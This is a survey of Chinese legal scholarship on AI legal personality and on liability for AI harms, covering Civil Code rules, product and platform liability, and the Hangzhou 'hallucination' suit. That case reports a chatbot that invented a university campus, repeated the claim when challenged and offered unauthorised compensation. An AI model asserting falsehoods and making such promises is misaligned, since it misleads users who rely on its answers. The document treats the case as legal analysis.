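# Chinese legal scholarship on AI legal personality and liability for AI harms

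## How the debate began and the Chinese law it starts from

Chinese legal scholarship on AI personality and liability, most of it published in Chinese law journals since about 2017, addresses two connected questions. The first is whether an AI system could have legal personality (民事主体资格), which would let it hold rights, owe duties and bear liability in its own name. The second is which people or companies should pay when an AI system causes harm. The scholars argue largely over general civil law because there is little other law on these questions. China had yet to enact a comprehensive AI law when the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, as the lawyer Sarah Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (2026).

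### The phrase in the 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national strategy for AI, the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), or New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Most of it concerns research, chips, training and industrial targets, such as a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan by 2030. It also sets a timetable for law, with some first regulations by 2020, an initial body of AI law by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030. In one paragraph on this legal work, the State Council asked for research into civil and criminal responsibility, a system of tracing and accountability, and clarity about the 人工智能法律主体, literally the "AI legal subject", and the related rights, duties and responsibilities.

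The Chinese phrase is ambiguous because it lacks the preposition that English would need. A "subject" in civil law is whoever can hold rights and duties. The phrase can mean AI *as* a legal subject, which would be a major step, or equally the legal subjects *in matters of* AI, meaning the people and companies responsible for it. The *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, uses "the main body of AI", which follows the everyday sense of 主体 and conveys neither legal meaning.

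The context favours the more ordinary reading. The phrase comes straight after the call for tracing and accountability, which only makes sense if someone can be held responsible, and just before a call for safety rules on self-driving cars and service robots. Elsewhere in the plan, 主体 refers to the companies and research bodies that innovate. This evidence is not conclusive, since those other uses are economic and not legal, but nothing else in the plan treats AI as a holder of rights.

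Some jurists took the bolder reading anyway. Guo Shaofei, an associate professor at Henan Normal University, quoted the phrase on the first page of *“电子人”法律主体论* (2018) ("On the electronic person as a legal subject") and proposed the name "electronic person" (电子人) for the subject it seemed to require, a new kind of legal person alongside humans and organisations. Yuan Zeng had already written about a "limited" legal personality for AI in the same journal, 东方法学 (*Oriental Law*), so the idea was in print within months of the plan.

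Guo drew much of the practical support from abroad. In 2010 Japanese authorities entered Paro, a furry robot seal used in elderly care, in a household register, with its inventor as the father. In February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google in a letter that the company's self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for Sophia, a talking robot that could not move about freely. These examples are weak support because the American letter concerned vehicle safety standards and gave the software neither property nor debts, and the other two did not settle who pays for an accident. Guo conceded that such recognition was still rare and in part only proposed.

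A more relevant example is the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robots. Paragraph 59 lists options to explore in a future impact assessment, including eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of electronic persons, who would have to make good the damage they cause. Parliament only asked for the option to be studied and did not make it law, but the proposal tied personality to compensation, and Chinese writers have had to deal with the two together ever since.

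### Whom the Civil Code counts as a person

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* in May 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. Article 2 lists three kinds of civil subject: natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. A natural person is a human being, who can hold rights from birth until death (Article 13). A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that holds rights and duties separately from the people who own or run it (Article 57). Unincorporated organisations include partnerships. AI systems are not listed, and only the legislature could add them.

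Intelligence is not a condition of legal personality, which matters for what follows. A newborn has the same capacity for rights as any adult (Articles 13 and 14), although a child under eight can perform a legal act, such as making a contract, only through a representative (Article 20). To be a legal person, an organisation must have a name, a governance structure, a domicile, and assets or funds (Article 58). The law requires assets because a legal person is liable for its debts with everything it owns (Article 60), so anyone dealing with it can at least ask how much it owns.

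### Three bases of liability

The rules on compensation for harm are in Book Seven of the *Civil Code of China* (2020), which replaced the earlier Tort Liability Law. The AI liability debate centers on two short articles near the beginning of Book Seven.

Under the first paragraph of Article 1165, a person who infringes another's rights through fault and causes damage is liable. This is fault liability, the default, and the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take proper care. The second paragraph covers presumed fault, where the defendant is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. Article 1166 covers no-fault (strict) liability, where the defendant is liable whether or not it was careless. Presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a law provides for them.

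The code's rules on schools illustrate the effect of the burden of proof. If a six-year-old is hurt at school, the school is liable unless it can prove that it fulfilled its duties of education and management (Article 1199). If the child is ten, the school is liable only if it failed in those duties, which the family must prove (Article 1200). If nobody can reconstruct what happened, the six-year-old's family wins and the ten-year-old's loses, even if the accidents were identical. This lack of evidence is likely to be normal in AI cases, because the company being sued usually holds the records that would explain a harmful output.

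An employer whose worker injures someone on the job is liable even if the employer was careful (Article 1191). So is a guardian whose child injures someone, though a diligent guardian may pay less (Article 1188). But a judge cannot extend such rules to AI just because they seem fair. Unless the AI system falls within a category that the legislature has singled out, liability depends on fault. The Supreme People's Court kept to this default in 2026. That is why so much Chinese writing on liability is about whether AI is a product.

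### Products, defects and online services

Under Article 1202, a producer is liable when a defect in its product causes harm to another person, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The victim may claim from either the producer or the seller, who then settle between themselves who bears the cost (Article 1203). The court can add punitive damages if a producer or seller knew of the defect and sold the product anyway, and someone died or suffered serious harm to health (Article 1207).

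The code does not define "product" or "defect", so lawyers use the definitions in the older Product Quality Law, which is available in English on the World Intellectual Property Organization's website. That law defines a product as something "processed or manufactured for sale" (Article 2) and excludes construction projects. A delivery robot clearly fits this definition. A free web-based chatbot is a harder case, because it is unclear whether anyone has manufactured or sold it in the sense the legislators intended.

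Article 46 defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to the property of others. Where a national or industry standard protects health and safety, failing to meet it is also a defect. This definition suits products such as brakes and batteries, but it is much less clear what counts as an unreasonable danger in a system whose typical harm is a false statement about someone's criminal record.

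Under Article 41, a producer is not liable if it proves any one of three things: that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that the science and technology of the time could not have revealed the defect. The last defence could cover a great deal of AI, since developers often learn what a model will do only after release. But under Article 1206 of the Civil Code, a producer that discovers a defect after release must act in time by stopping sales, issuing a warning or recalling the product. If it does not, it is liable for the additional harm its delay causes.

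These definitions may change, though apparently not soon. The current text is the *Product Quality Law of the People's Republic of China* as amended in 2018. A draft revision went out for public comment in October 2023, and SESEC, a European standards office in Beijing, circulated it in English as *Product Quality Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). However, the legislature's work plan for 2026 does not list a revision.

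The other ready-made category is the online service. Under Article 1194, users and service providers are each liable for their own infringements online. Articles 1195 to 1197 cover providers whose users infringe, mainly through a notice rule. The victim sends the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. The provider must forward it to the user and take necessary measures in time, such as deleting or blocking the content. If it does not, it is jointly liable with the user for the additional harm its inaction causes, and the victim can collect that part in full from either of them. The user may reply with a declaration of non-infringement, which the provider forwards to the complainant. The provider must then lift the measures unless it hears within a reasonable time that the complainant has gone to the authorities or to court. A provider that knew or should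 have known of the infringement must act without waiting for a notice (Article 1197).

Legislators wrote this law for cases where one person posts something, a platform hosts it and another person is harmed. Generative AI fits this pattern poorly because the user types a request but the provider's model generates the harmful text, so it is unclear whether the provider is still a host or is now closer to an author.

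### Why the two questions are linked

In November 2016, a robot called Xiao Pang ("Little Fatty") malfunctioned at a technology fair in Shenzhen, smashed the glass of a display stand without being commanded to, and injured one person. Wang Liming, a professor of civil law at Renmin University, recounts the accident in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New challenges to civil law scholarship in the age of AI", 2018). The accident is a useful test of either position on AI legal personality.

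If the robot is a thing, the injured visitor has to claim against a human or a company, which could be the manufacturer, the seller, the exhibitor who switched it on, or whoever wrote the software. Denying the robot personality does not settle which of them is liable. If the robot is a person and owes the compensation itself, it is unclear what it would pay with. Wang raises both questions in a passage on AI that infringes copyright, asking where the robot's property would come from if it is a legal subject, and whether the victim should pursue the producer and seller or the robot's owner if it is not.

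Granting legal personality to a robot with no money would leave the visitor worse off if it also released the people behind the robot from liability, much as a company's separate personality ordinarily protects its shareholders. Anyone who grants personality therefore has to add a fund, an insurance policy or a human guarantor, and so still has to decide which humans pay. The code already has a similar arrangement for children. Under Article 1188, a child who has assets pays for the harm out of them, and the guardian covers the shortfall.

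Wang argued that robots should not become civil subjects for now. Wang's reasons were that people made them as objects, their conduct depends on their algorithms, they lack a human capacity for independent thought, and they cannot yet hold rights and duties on their own. The last reason is weaker than it seems, because companies could not hold rights and duties either until the law allowed it. Wang did not rule out a different answer if the technology came to match human thinking. In the meantime, Wang thought the creator or manager should pay for harm under the existing laws on torts and product quality, and expected those laws to be adequate for some time.

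Wang is less confident later in the article. Wang argues that a robot differs from an ordinary product because it runs on its own algorithm, so the inventor of the program should be liable, not only the manufacturer, but adds that many people may have written the program and that finding the one responsible may be very difficult. On driverless cars, Wang would let the victim of a mechanical failure claim from the driver, but thinks it unfair for the driver to bear the whole loss when the driving software has failed. Wang leaves open how to divide the loss, and proposes compulsory insurance so that victims would at least receive something. The case over the first pedestrian death involving a driverless car, in Arizona in March 2018, had just been settled, so there was no court judgment to learn from.

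Legislators have since proposed a rule for one narrow matter, traffic violations by self-driving cars. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went before the legislature's Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, would make manufacturers and importers responsible for these violations, according to Zhang Cong (2026) in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*, a *People's Daily* account of the session. The rule does not concern compensation for the injured, but it treats the company, not the car, as responsible.

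### How a journal argument can reach the law

Wang's article appeared in 2018, in the same issue of *Oriental Law* as Guo's, while the legislature was still compiling the Civil Code. Wang ends it by asking the drafters to take account of AI and write suitable rules. The finished code has the same three kinds of legal subject and no chapter on AI liability. Wang wanted that outcome on personality, but it hardly proves that the article influenced the drafters, since leaving the list unchanged was also the easiest option. The drafters largely did not add the new liability rules Wang requested, which is one reason the debate has continued under the old categories.

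In its legislative work plan for 2026, the Standing Committee promises to consult the public on draft laws and work more closely with the China Law Society, think tanks and research institutes, so that research informs legislation. The plan lists a law on the "healthy development" of AI among projects still being researched and drafted, with no date for deliberation. Scholars have already written drafts of their own. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), and a group including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun wrote a rival *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Both drafts are unofficial and have no legal force.

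The remaining route is through the Supreme People's Court. Zhao explains that the court's 2026 Opinions are a policy document that guides judges nationwide in applying existing laws but creates no new ones. Courts could therefore adopt a scholar's theory of what counts as fault in running an AI service without any change to the Civil Code, but recognizing electronic persons would require the legislature to act.

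## Whether an AI system should have legal personality

Only the legislature could add AI to the Civil Code's list of civil subjects, so Chinese scholars have mostly argued about whether lawmakers should. Shi Guanbin (2019), a law professor at Hainan University, surveyed the debate in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On civil legal personality for AI") and found scholars sharply divided on whether the law could coherently grant AI legal personality and whether there was any need to.

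### The case for an electronic person

Guo defines an electronic person as an electronic machine or system with features of human intelligence and some autonomy. It need not have a body, so software can qualify. The definition excludes cash machines because they only follow steps that people fixed in advance.

Guo argues that an AI system is no longer an object that people simply control, because it makes some decisions that nobody dictated. The law has sometimes treated animals and lifeless things as subjects, and Guo infers from this that it could recognize another kind of subject. Guo also argues that existing legal subjects all have an existence of their own, certain capacities and a moral element, and concludes that electronic persons have them too.

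Guo also makes a practical argument for legal personality. Suppose a care robot notices that supplies are running low and orders good but expensive ones, which the patient considers a waste of money. Guo reasons that if the robot is a thing, the patient has to pay. If it is an electronic person, it acted as the patient's agent, and the rules of agency decide whether the order binds the patient. Guo expects this to make people trust robots more. Under Article 171 of the Civil Code, an agent who exceeds its authority does not normally bind the principal, but a seller who acted in good faith can claim from the agent. If the robot has no money, the seller therefore bears the loss instead of the patient.

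The historical argument for AI legal personality relies on imperfect precedents. Jia Jian (2021), in *被害者視角* ("The victim's perspective"), mentions a 1979 American case named after the palila, a Hawaiian bird. The judge gave the state two years to end grazing on the mountain where the bird lived. The judgment imposed duties on the state but none on the bird, so it is a precedent for protecting something, not for holding it liable. Shi points to enslaved people and women, whom the law once excluded and later admitted. These are stronger examples of legal change, but they concern human beings whom the law had wronged.

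The more recent *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("AI's status as a fictional legal subject revisited", 2024) defends AI personality on openly practical grounds. It treats personality as a legal fiction that lawmakers would model on the human person and keep only because it served human interests in efficiency and order. The scheme would include a supervisor, rules on assets and liability, and procedures for creating and ending each AI person.

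### Personality with a human behind it

Several jurists would give AI some rights and duties while keeping a human or company answerable for it. Sun Zhanli's *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An analysis of the legal personality of intelligent robots", 2018) summarises a 2017 article by Yuan Zeng on limited personality. In Sun's summary, Yuan argued that AI can act independently and so can hold rights and duties, but can bear the consequences of its acts only to a limited extent. Yuan therefore proposed limited personality, with special liability rules and compulsory insurance.

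In *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* ("AI legal personality revisited from a functional perspective"), Yuan Zeng (2020) argued that the law grants personality to solve practical problems, as it did for companies. Yuan's first rule of liability is "piercing the AI veil". The phrase comes from company law, where a court pierces the veil when it makes shareholders pay a company's debts. This is an exception for companies, but Yuan would make it the starting point for AI, so an AI's separate personality would have little effect on liability.

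In *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking legal status for AI"), Sun Na (2024) of Xi'an Jiaotong University argues that the law should treat AI as a person of limited capacity, with a guardian. Sun Na reasons that generative AI is moving towards general intelligence, citing its capacity for thought and understanding, its ability to interact across the virtual and real worlds, and parameter counts approaching the scale of the human brain. Parameter count is a poor reason, since the law has never measured capacity by brain size. The guardianship idea is more interesting because the rules already exist. Under Article 19 of the Civil Code, a child of eight or older can make contracts alone if they suit the child's age and intelligence, and otherwise needs the guardian's consent. Similarly, an AI system might be allowed to buy printer paper on its own but need its guardian's approval to rent an office.

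A guardian's central duty is to act in the ward's best interests, and a guardian may dispose of the ward's property only to protect those interests (Article 35). Businesses use AI for their own benefit, and a company that had to run its AI for the AI's sake would have little reason to buy it. Sun Na's proposal would therefore need a form of guardianship without that duty.

Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022) avoid this problem in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设* ("The construction of a private-law personality for AI"). They propose a "technical person" (技术人), created by registration, that could take part in property dealings but not in family law. It would need assets, though with no compulsory minimum. If these ran out, creditors could claim the rest from the owner or manager, much as they can with a partnership. Wang and Wang add that the legislature might cap what the owner pays, because AI behaviour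 is hard to predict. Such a cap could leave an injured person without full compensation.

### The case against

Feng Jie (2019), a lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce, rejects every form of legal personality for AI, including limited personality. *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A jurisprudential reflection on the legal status of AI") argues that there is no halfway status between subject and object. A company has fewer rights than a human being, but it is still fully a legal subject. Supporters of limited personality therefore have to justify making AI fully a legal subject too.

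Feng Jie sets two conditions for being a legal subject. The first is a capacity of will, which means being able to be aware of one's rights and duties, choose whether to use a right, and adjust one's conduct to a duty. The second is the legal qualification to hold rights and duties, which lawmakers grant or refuse for policy reasons. Enslaved people, for example, had the capacity of will but lacked the legal qualification.

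Feng Jie argues that chimpanzees lack the will required for legal personality, even though they recognise themselves in mirrors and mourn their dead. A chimpanzee whose keeper hits it for stealing a banana learns that stealing leads to pain, but not that stealing is wrong. Feng Jie thinks a robot is in the same position, because it can find regularities in data and change its behaviour after a bad result, but does not understand the idea of "ought". Feng Jie also sees no human purpose in granting robots the legal qualification for personality, and therefore places them closer to animals than to companies.

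Other opponents reach this conclusion for different reasons. According to Shi, Yang Lixin's 2018 article holds that AI lacks a human body and brain and must remain an object, although its term "artificial human-like personality" (人工类人格) sounds like a form of limited personality. Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定* ("Against civil legal personality for AI"), point out that AI can be copied, has no individuality and owns nothing. Copying is a real difficulty because, if a company runs ten thousand copies of one model and one causes harm, it is unclear whether that copy, the model or all ten thousand copies would be liable. Registration could settle this by decree, but someone would have to decide what counts as one legal person, and decide again after each update.

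### Whether a legal subject needs a will

A newborn baby is an obvious counterexample to Feng Jie's test, because it has full capacity for rights under the Civil Code but no idea of duty. Shi makes a similar point about people who legally have no capacity to act. Feng Jie accounts for companies by saying that the law attributes their human officers' will to them. The same reasoning would cover a baby with a parent, but it could also cover an AI system with a human representative. Feng Jie replies that no such human exists, since an advanced robot acts on its own "will". But that describes the present arrangement, which a statute could change, so the argument has to rest on policy.

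Another question is how to tell whether an AI has a will. Guo looks at behaviour and argues that a driverless car shows judgment, much as a human driver does, when it slows down, waits at lights and avoids obstacles. By that standard, AI has advanced considerably since 2019, when Feng Jie wrote that a robot could match a case to earlier ones but could not grasp the legal meaning of the facts or why like cases deserve like treatment. Language models now readily explain both.

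Opponents can say that a system may explain something without understanding it. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An ontological analysis of generative AI as a subject"), report that critics use the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Li, Bai and Xiong think the existing objections are too shallow, and add that a subject needs self-awareness, a body and social relations, none of which generative AI has. They also write that generative AI solves only closed computational problems and cannot set its own plans, but AI agents have made that claim out of date. The point about self-awareness still stands, but no amount of good performance could refute it, so a court could hardly use it as a test.

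*有限理性存在者* ("Beings of bounded rationality", 2024) attempts a compromise by lowering the threshold for legal personality. It would admit robots that have a "counterfactual" causal capacity and give them graded rights. But a lower threshold only shows that AI could qualify. Companies became legal persons without meeting any mental test, so a legislature could make AI systems legal persons without a theory of consciousness.

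### Whether companies are a precedent

Supporters of AI personality point out that a company has no body or mind, yet can own land, sue and owe money. Shi adds that companies have always been instruments for human profit, so making AI a legal person need not degrade human beings. This part of the analogy with companies holds, and it refutes the claim that legal personality is by nature reserved for humans.

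It does not give a reason to use the power. Feng Jie explains that a company is a way of organising people. Its officers make its decisions, its members share in its property, and its rights and duties break down into theirs. Its separate status gives the company's creditors a claim on its assets ahead of the shareholders' personal creditors. It also stops investors from pulling their money out when the company is in trouble, and usually limits their loss to what they put in. People formed companies to get these benefits, but a robot has no members who need them.

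Li, Bai and Xiong made the same reply in 2025, arguing that a company depends on human beings and that a fully independent AI would be different in kind. They are right about the difference, but it does not follow that the law could never make such an AI a legal person. A simpler objection is that an owner who wants to keep an AI business and its debts apart from other property can already set up a company to run it. The company will have a name, assets and human officers, and the AI system can remain its property.

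### Whether victims would be better off

The case for legal personality would be much stronger if it ensured that injured people were compensated. Under a scheme Shi proposes to do this, each AI system would leave the factory with compulsory insurance, which would serve as its starting assets, as registered capital does for a company. The owner would hold anything the AI earned. After an accident, compensation would come first from the insurance and then from the earnings. The owner could then insure the system again, but if no insurer would cover it, the system would have to stop taking part in civil transactions. An owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for everything it did.

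Suppose an AI system with a fund of 1 million yuan and no earnings causes 3 million yuan of harm. Suppose also that its owner can afford to pay, and that no producer or other defendant is liable. The outcomes under different rules, in yuan, are as follows.

| Rule | Fund or insurer pays | Owner pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a person, owner shielded | 1 million | 0 | 2 million |
| AI is a person, owner covers up to 1 million more | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
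| AI is a person, owner covers the whole shortfall | 1 million | 2 million | 0 |
| AI is a thing with insurance, owner not liable | 1 million | 0 | 2 million |
| AI is a thing with insurance, owner liable | 1 million | 2 million | 0 |

If the law shields the owner, the victim bears 2 million yuan. Under Shi's scheme, the system's earnings would reduce this loss, but Shi also lets the owner dispose of them, so a careful owner would withdraw them early. The ban on running an uninsured system protects only later victims. One of Feng Jie's objections to treating animals as legal subjects applies equally here: a pet's owner could set aside a sum as the pet's independent property, refuse to pay an injured person anything beyond it, and so escape part of the compensation.

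If legal personality for the AI does not shield its owner from liability, the victim recovers everything, but would recover the same amount if the AI were a thing and the owner were liable for it. Personality then adds a registered name to sue and a publicly known fund, which a register and compulsory insurance can provide without it, as they do for cars. A guarantee from the owner would help victims when the owner was careful and existing law would make nobody pay. But that help would come from making the owner pay regardless of fault, which the legislature could do without granting the AI personality.

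One argument for limiting the liability of the people behind an AI system is that it encourages people to build and use AI. Guo favours a two-layer structure partly because it narrows the liability of the humans behind the electronic person. Feng Jie accepts that society might tolerate a fund that leaves some losses uncovered, for the sake of the industry, but says the fund itself would then be the legal person. Either arrangement would leave injured people to bear some of their own losses. Li, Bai and Xiong fear that personality would also give producers and users a lawful way to shift blame. They cite a death involving a da Vinci surgical robot, which an investigation attributed mainly to the surgeon's error. They say that in such accidents operators tend to blame the machine, while manufacturers find technical grounds for escaping liability.

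Shi concluded that personality was possible but not urgent, since product liability and insurance could deal with self-driving cars. A scholar had proposed personality as the solution for these cars in the same year, though Shi believed that none had. Feng Jue's *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* ("The asset basis for sharing liability in self-driving accidents") cites Xu Zhongyuan's 2019 article on an "instrumental personality" for smart cars, and describes a proposal for manufacturers, developers and drivers to set up a fund that would answer for the car's accidents. Feng Jue opposes the proposal, and argues that those who want the new status must prove both that it is needed and that it is a reasonable means to its end. The figures above suggest that this would be hard to prove.

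### Whether the question is a real one

Some scholars think the debate is a waste of effort. According to Shi, Liu Yanhong's 2019 article calls much AI law scholarship "anti-intellectual" and attacks the work on criminal responsibility in particular. Zheng Ge argued in 2017 that an electronic person is superfluous because humans always pay in the end. Zhu Yichen (2024), in *人工智能的法律主体地位之争* ("The dispute over AI's legal status"), argues that a real legal question concerns either new conduct that existing law cannot govern or the foundations of law itself. Zhu classes AI personality as a pseudo-problem, meaning a question that requires no substantial change in how existing law applies.

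The result of Zhu's test depends on the proposal. If the owner remains liable for the full loss, personality barely affects compensation, and the complaint is fair. If the owner is shielded, personality moves 2 million yuan from one party to another in the hypothetical case, which is a substantial change. It would also change the legal result of the care robot's shopping. The critics have a stronger case when they object to scholars debating the rights of imaginary machines while the liability of actual companies remains unclear.

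Scholars still disagree about whether AI should have legal personality. Both sides published new arguments in 2024, and Li, Bai and Xiong still described opinion as divided in 2025. Opponents have a clearer advantage in the law, because the Civil Code does not include AI as a subject, a Hangzhou court has held that AI has no civil subject status, and the 2026 Opinions could not give it that status.

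### Criminal responsibility

Criminal lawyers have had a parallel dispute. In 2018 Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia argued that a robot should bear criminal responsibility if deep learning gave it a consciousness and will of its own and it then did serious harm outside its programming. Ye Liangfang (2019), a professor at Zhejiang University, replied in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a qualified subject of criminal responsibility?") that no AI could ever qualify. Ye's first premise was that AI performs well only in single fields and faces nearly insurmountable obstacles in working across them. This is out of date, since one general-purpose model can now write software, solve advanced mathematical problems and discuss a contract. Ye separately claimed that consciousness can neither arise in a machine nor be put there by people, because it develops through a human life. AI's wider abilities do not refute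 this claim, but Ye offers little support for the assumption that consciousness can arise only in that way.

The argument about punishment is stronger. Ye says that punishment deters because people fear it, and a program does not fear being destroyed or having its data deleted. Fining a company works because the loss reaches shareholders, who then have a reason to improve how it is run. Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* ("A legal and philosophical case against AI criminal responsibility"), also argue that neither weak nor strong AI bears criminal responsibility, because both are machines that humans can control. Deleting a dangerous system may still be sensible because it prevents further harm, but this is a safety measure, like scrapping a faulty car, and requires no finding of guilt.

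## Who should pay when AI causes harm

If an AI system cannot owe compensation, the victim has to claim from its developer, its provider or a user. Chinese scholars disagree mainly about what the victim should have to prove. Some would keep the Civil Code's default of fault liability. Others would treat AI as a product whose maker is liable for defects, or treat the provider as an online platform that must act once it learns of the harm. A Chinese court had to choose between fault liability and product liability in a dispute over a university campus.

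### The campus that did not exist

On 29 June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer included a campus that the university did not have. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's official admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, as Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) report in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'").

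Accounts differ on whether the court ruled in December 2025 or January 2026, but December is more likely. Song Haiyan and Wang Mo (2026) published a lawyers' note on the judgment, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, as early as 12 January. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, written after the new year, dates the dismissal to the previous month.

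The court first found that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. It reasoned that AI is not a civil subject, so it cannot make a declaration of intent (意思表示), the expression of will behind any binding promise, or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to convey its own decision or indicated that it would be bound by the output, and Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer. A shop that let a chatbot handle its refunds would have a weaker defense on most of these points.

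Next, the court held that the chatbot was a service under China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, and not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. Liang also complained only of a missed opportunity and extra costs, and not of harm to a right such as property or reputation. For purely economic loss of this kind, the court looked for a breach of a duty of care, and it described three duties:

- A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
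- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where major interests are at stake.
- It must take the measures usual in the industry to make answers more reliable, such as having the model retrieve documents before it answers.

The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and its system used retrieval. The court found that the company was not at fault. Choosing a university is arguably an occasion for the immediate warning, but the court accepted the standing notices as sufficient. It also found no evidence that Liang had suffered any loss or that the false answer had affected Liang's application. Neither side appealed.

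Those last findings limit what the case shows about liability rules. A claimant who proves neither damage nor causation also loses under product liability, so Liang would have lost whichever rule the court chose.

### Keeping fault as the default

Wang Liming, who in 2018 expected existing tort and product law to be adequate for robots, has since become a leading advocate of fault liability for generative AI. Xu Wei (2025) cites Wang for that position in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* ("Damages for torts by generative AI providers"), and Wang returned to the subject in *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对* (2026) ("The tort risks of generative AI revisited"). This position uses an "existing level of technology" test, under which fault depends on whether the provider took the precautions that were feasible when the harm occurred.

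Hong Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (2026) makes the general case for fault-based liability. Wu distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and denies that calling an activity "high-risk" can by itself justify no-fault liability. A fault standard lets a court examine what each party did, which is useful when a developer, a provider and a user all contributed to the harm. A provider still could not automatically avoid liability by blaming the user or invoking the notice rule, even where the user's conduct directly caused the harm. Wu would exempt only non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while accepting that open release may make misuse easier.

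Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) proposes a partial exception in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* ("Tort liability for incorrect personal information generated by AI"). Zhu would presume fault where the defendant infringes as a processor of personal information, and require proof of fault elsewhere. This needs no new statute, because Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law already presumes fault against processors. But a false statement about a named person is incorrect personal information, so if generating one counts as processing, the exception would cover most AI defamation.

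Zhu also proposes borrowing the code's rule on objects thrown from buildings (Article 1254) when nobody can establish whether the provider or the user caused the error. Under that rule, if nobody can identify who threw the object, the occupants who might have thrown it compensate the victim. It seems harsh to make a user who only asked a question compensate the victim on this basis.

### Treating AI as a product

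In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* ("AI harm, traditional tort law and the legislative response"), Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2021) of Zhengzhou University propose extending product liability. They argue that fault liability does not work when a machine operates on its own, because the user is not doing anything and the machine cannot be careless. Product liability works better, but it covers only the producer and the seller, while many failures originate with a separate company that designed the software. They would therefore also hold the designer liable regardless of fault. The victim could claim from any of the three, and whoever paid could recover the money from the one responsible.

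The victim would still have to show, from the system's outward behaviour, that its design caused the harm. The designer would then have to prove that the design was not defective or did not cause the harm. Ning and Li would also count a breach of ethical norms as a defect, for example when a chatbot learns abusive language from people and insults a user.

They would rarely allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. A designer knows in advance that a learning system will make decisions nobody can predict and so, in their view, cannot later plead that unpredictability. For language models this would nearly abolish the defence, since every developer knows that these models generate false information. Zheng Zhifeng (2024) is more moderate in *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating product liability for AI"), published in the journal 法律科学. Zheng would narrow the defence according to how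 risky the system is and require producers to keep monitoring their systems after release. Unlike Wu, Zheng sees no need for a separate open-source defence.

Ning and Li had equipment in mind, such as driverless cars and robots. Zheng goes further and argues that a product need not be tangible, so even the information an AI system outputs can be a product. Whether a system is a product or a service would then depend on its type.

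The Hangzhou court gave four reasons, of varying strength, for rejecting product liability. The best is that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard for judging defects. That reason would not cover software with one fixed task, such as calculating drug doses, which fits Zheng's case-by-case approach. The court also reasoned that generated text is not usually highly dangerous, but high danger is the basis of a different no-fault rule, and product liability also covers defects in ordinary goods such as kettles. Its third reason, that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control the output, is about fault, which product liability is meant to disregard.

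The fourth was that no-fault liability might hold back the industry. In a comment on the case, Xiao Wan, a judge at the court, warned that overly strict law this early could have a "chilling effect". This is a legitimate policy argument, but accepting it means that people harmed by careful companies bear their own losses for the industry's benefit.

### Treating the provider as a platform

Yang Xianbin (2024) argues in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* ("The indirect liability of generative AI providers and its limits") that a provider both produces content and manages a platform, and that as a manager it must review content for safety. If it fails to do so, Yang would normally impose supplementary liability, under which the provider pays part of what the main wrongdoer does not pay, in proportion to its own failure, and can then recover that money from the wrongdoer. A provider that knew or should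 have known of the infringement would be jointly liable and might owe punitive damages. This approach works when a user sets out to produce a fake nude of a colleague, but it works badly when an innocent question produces a false accusation of a crime, because there is no main wrongdoer whose liability the provider could supplement.

In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Copyright liability of generative AI platforms"), which covers only copyright, Xiong Qi (2025) would continue to apply the notice rule. Xiong points out that the platform does not store the infringing picture beforehand, cannot decide what a given prompt will produce, and does not publish the result, since the user decides whether to do that. In these respects it resembles a search engine. Under the 2023 interim rules, providers bear the responsibilities of content producers, but Xiong argues that these are administrative rules and should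 not decide a private copyright claim. The same objection applies to the Hangzhou court's use of the rules to classify a chatbot as a service.

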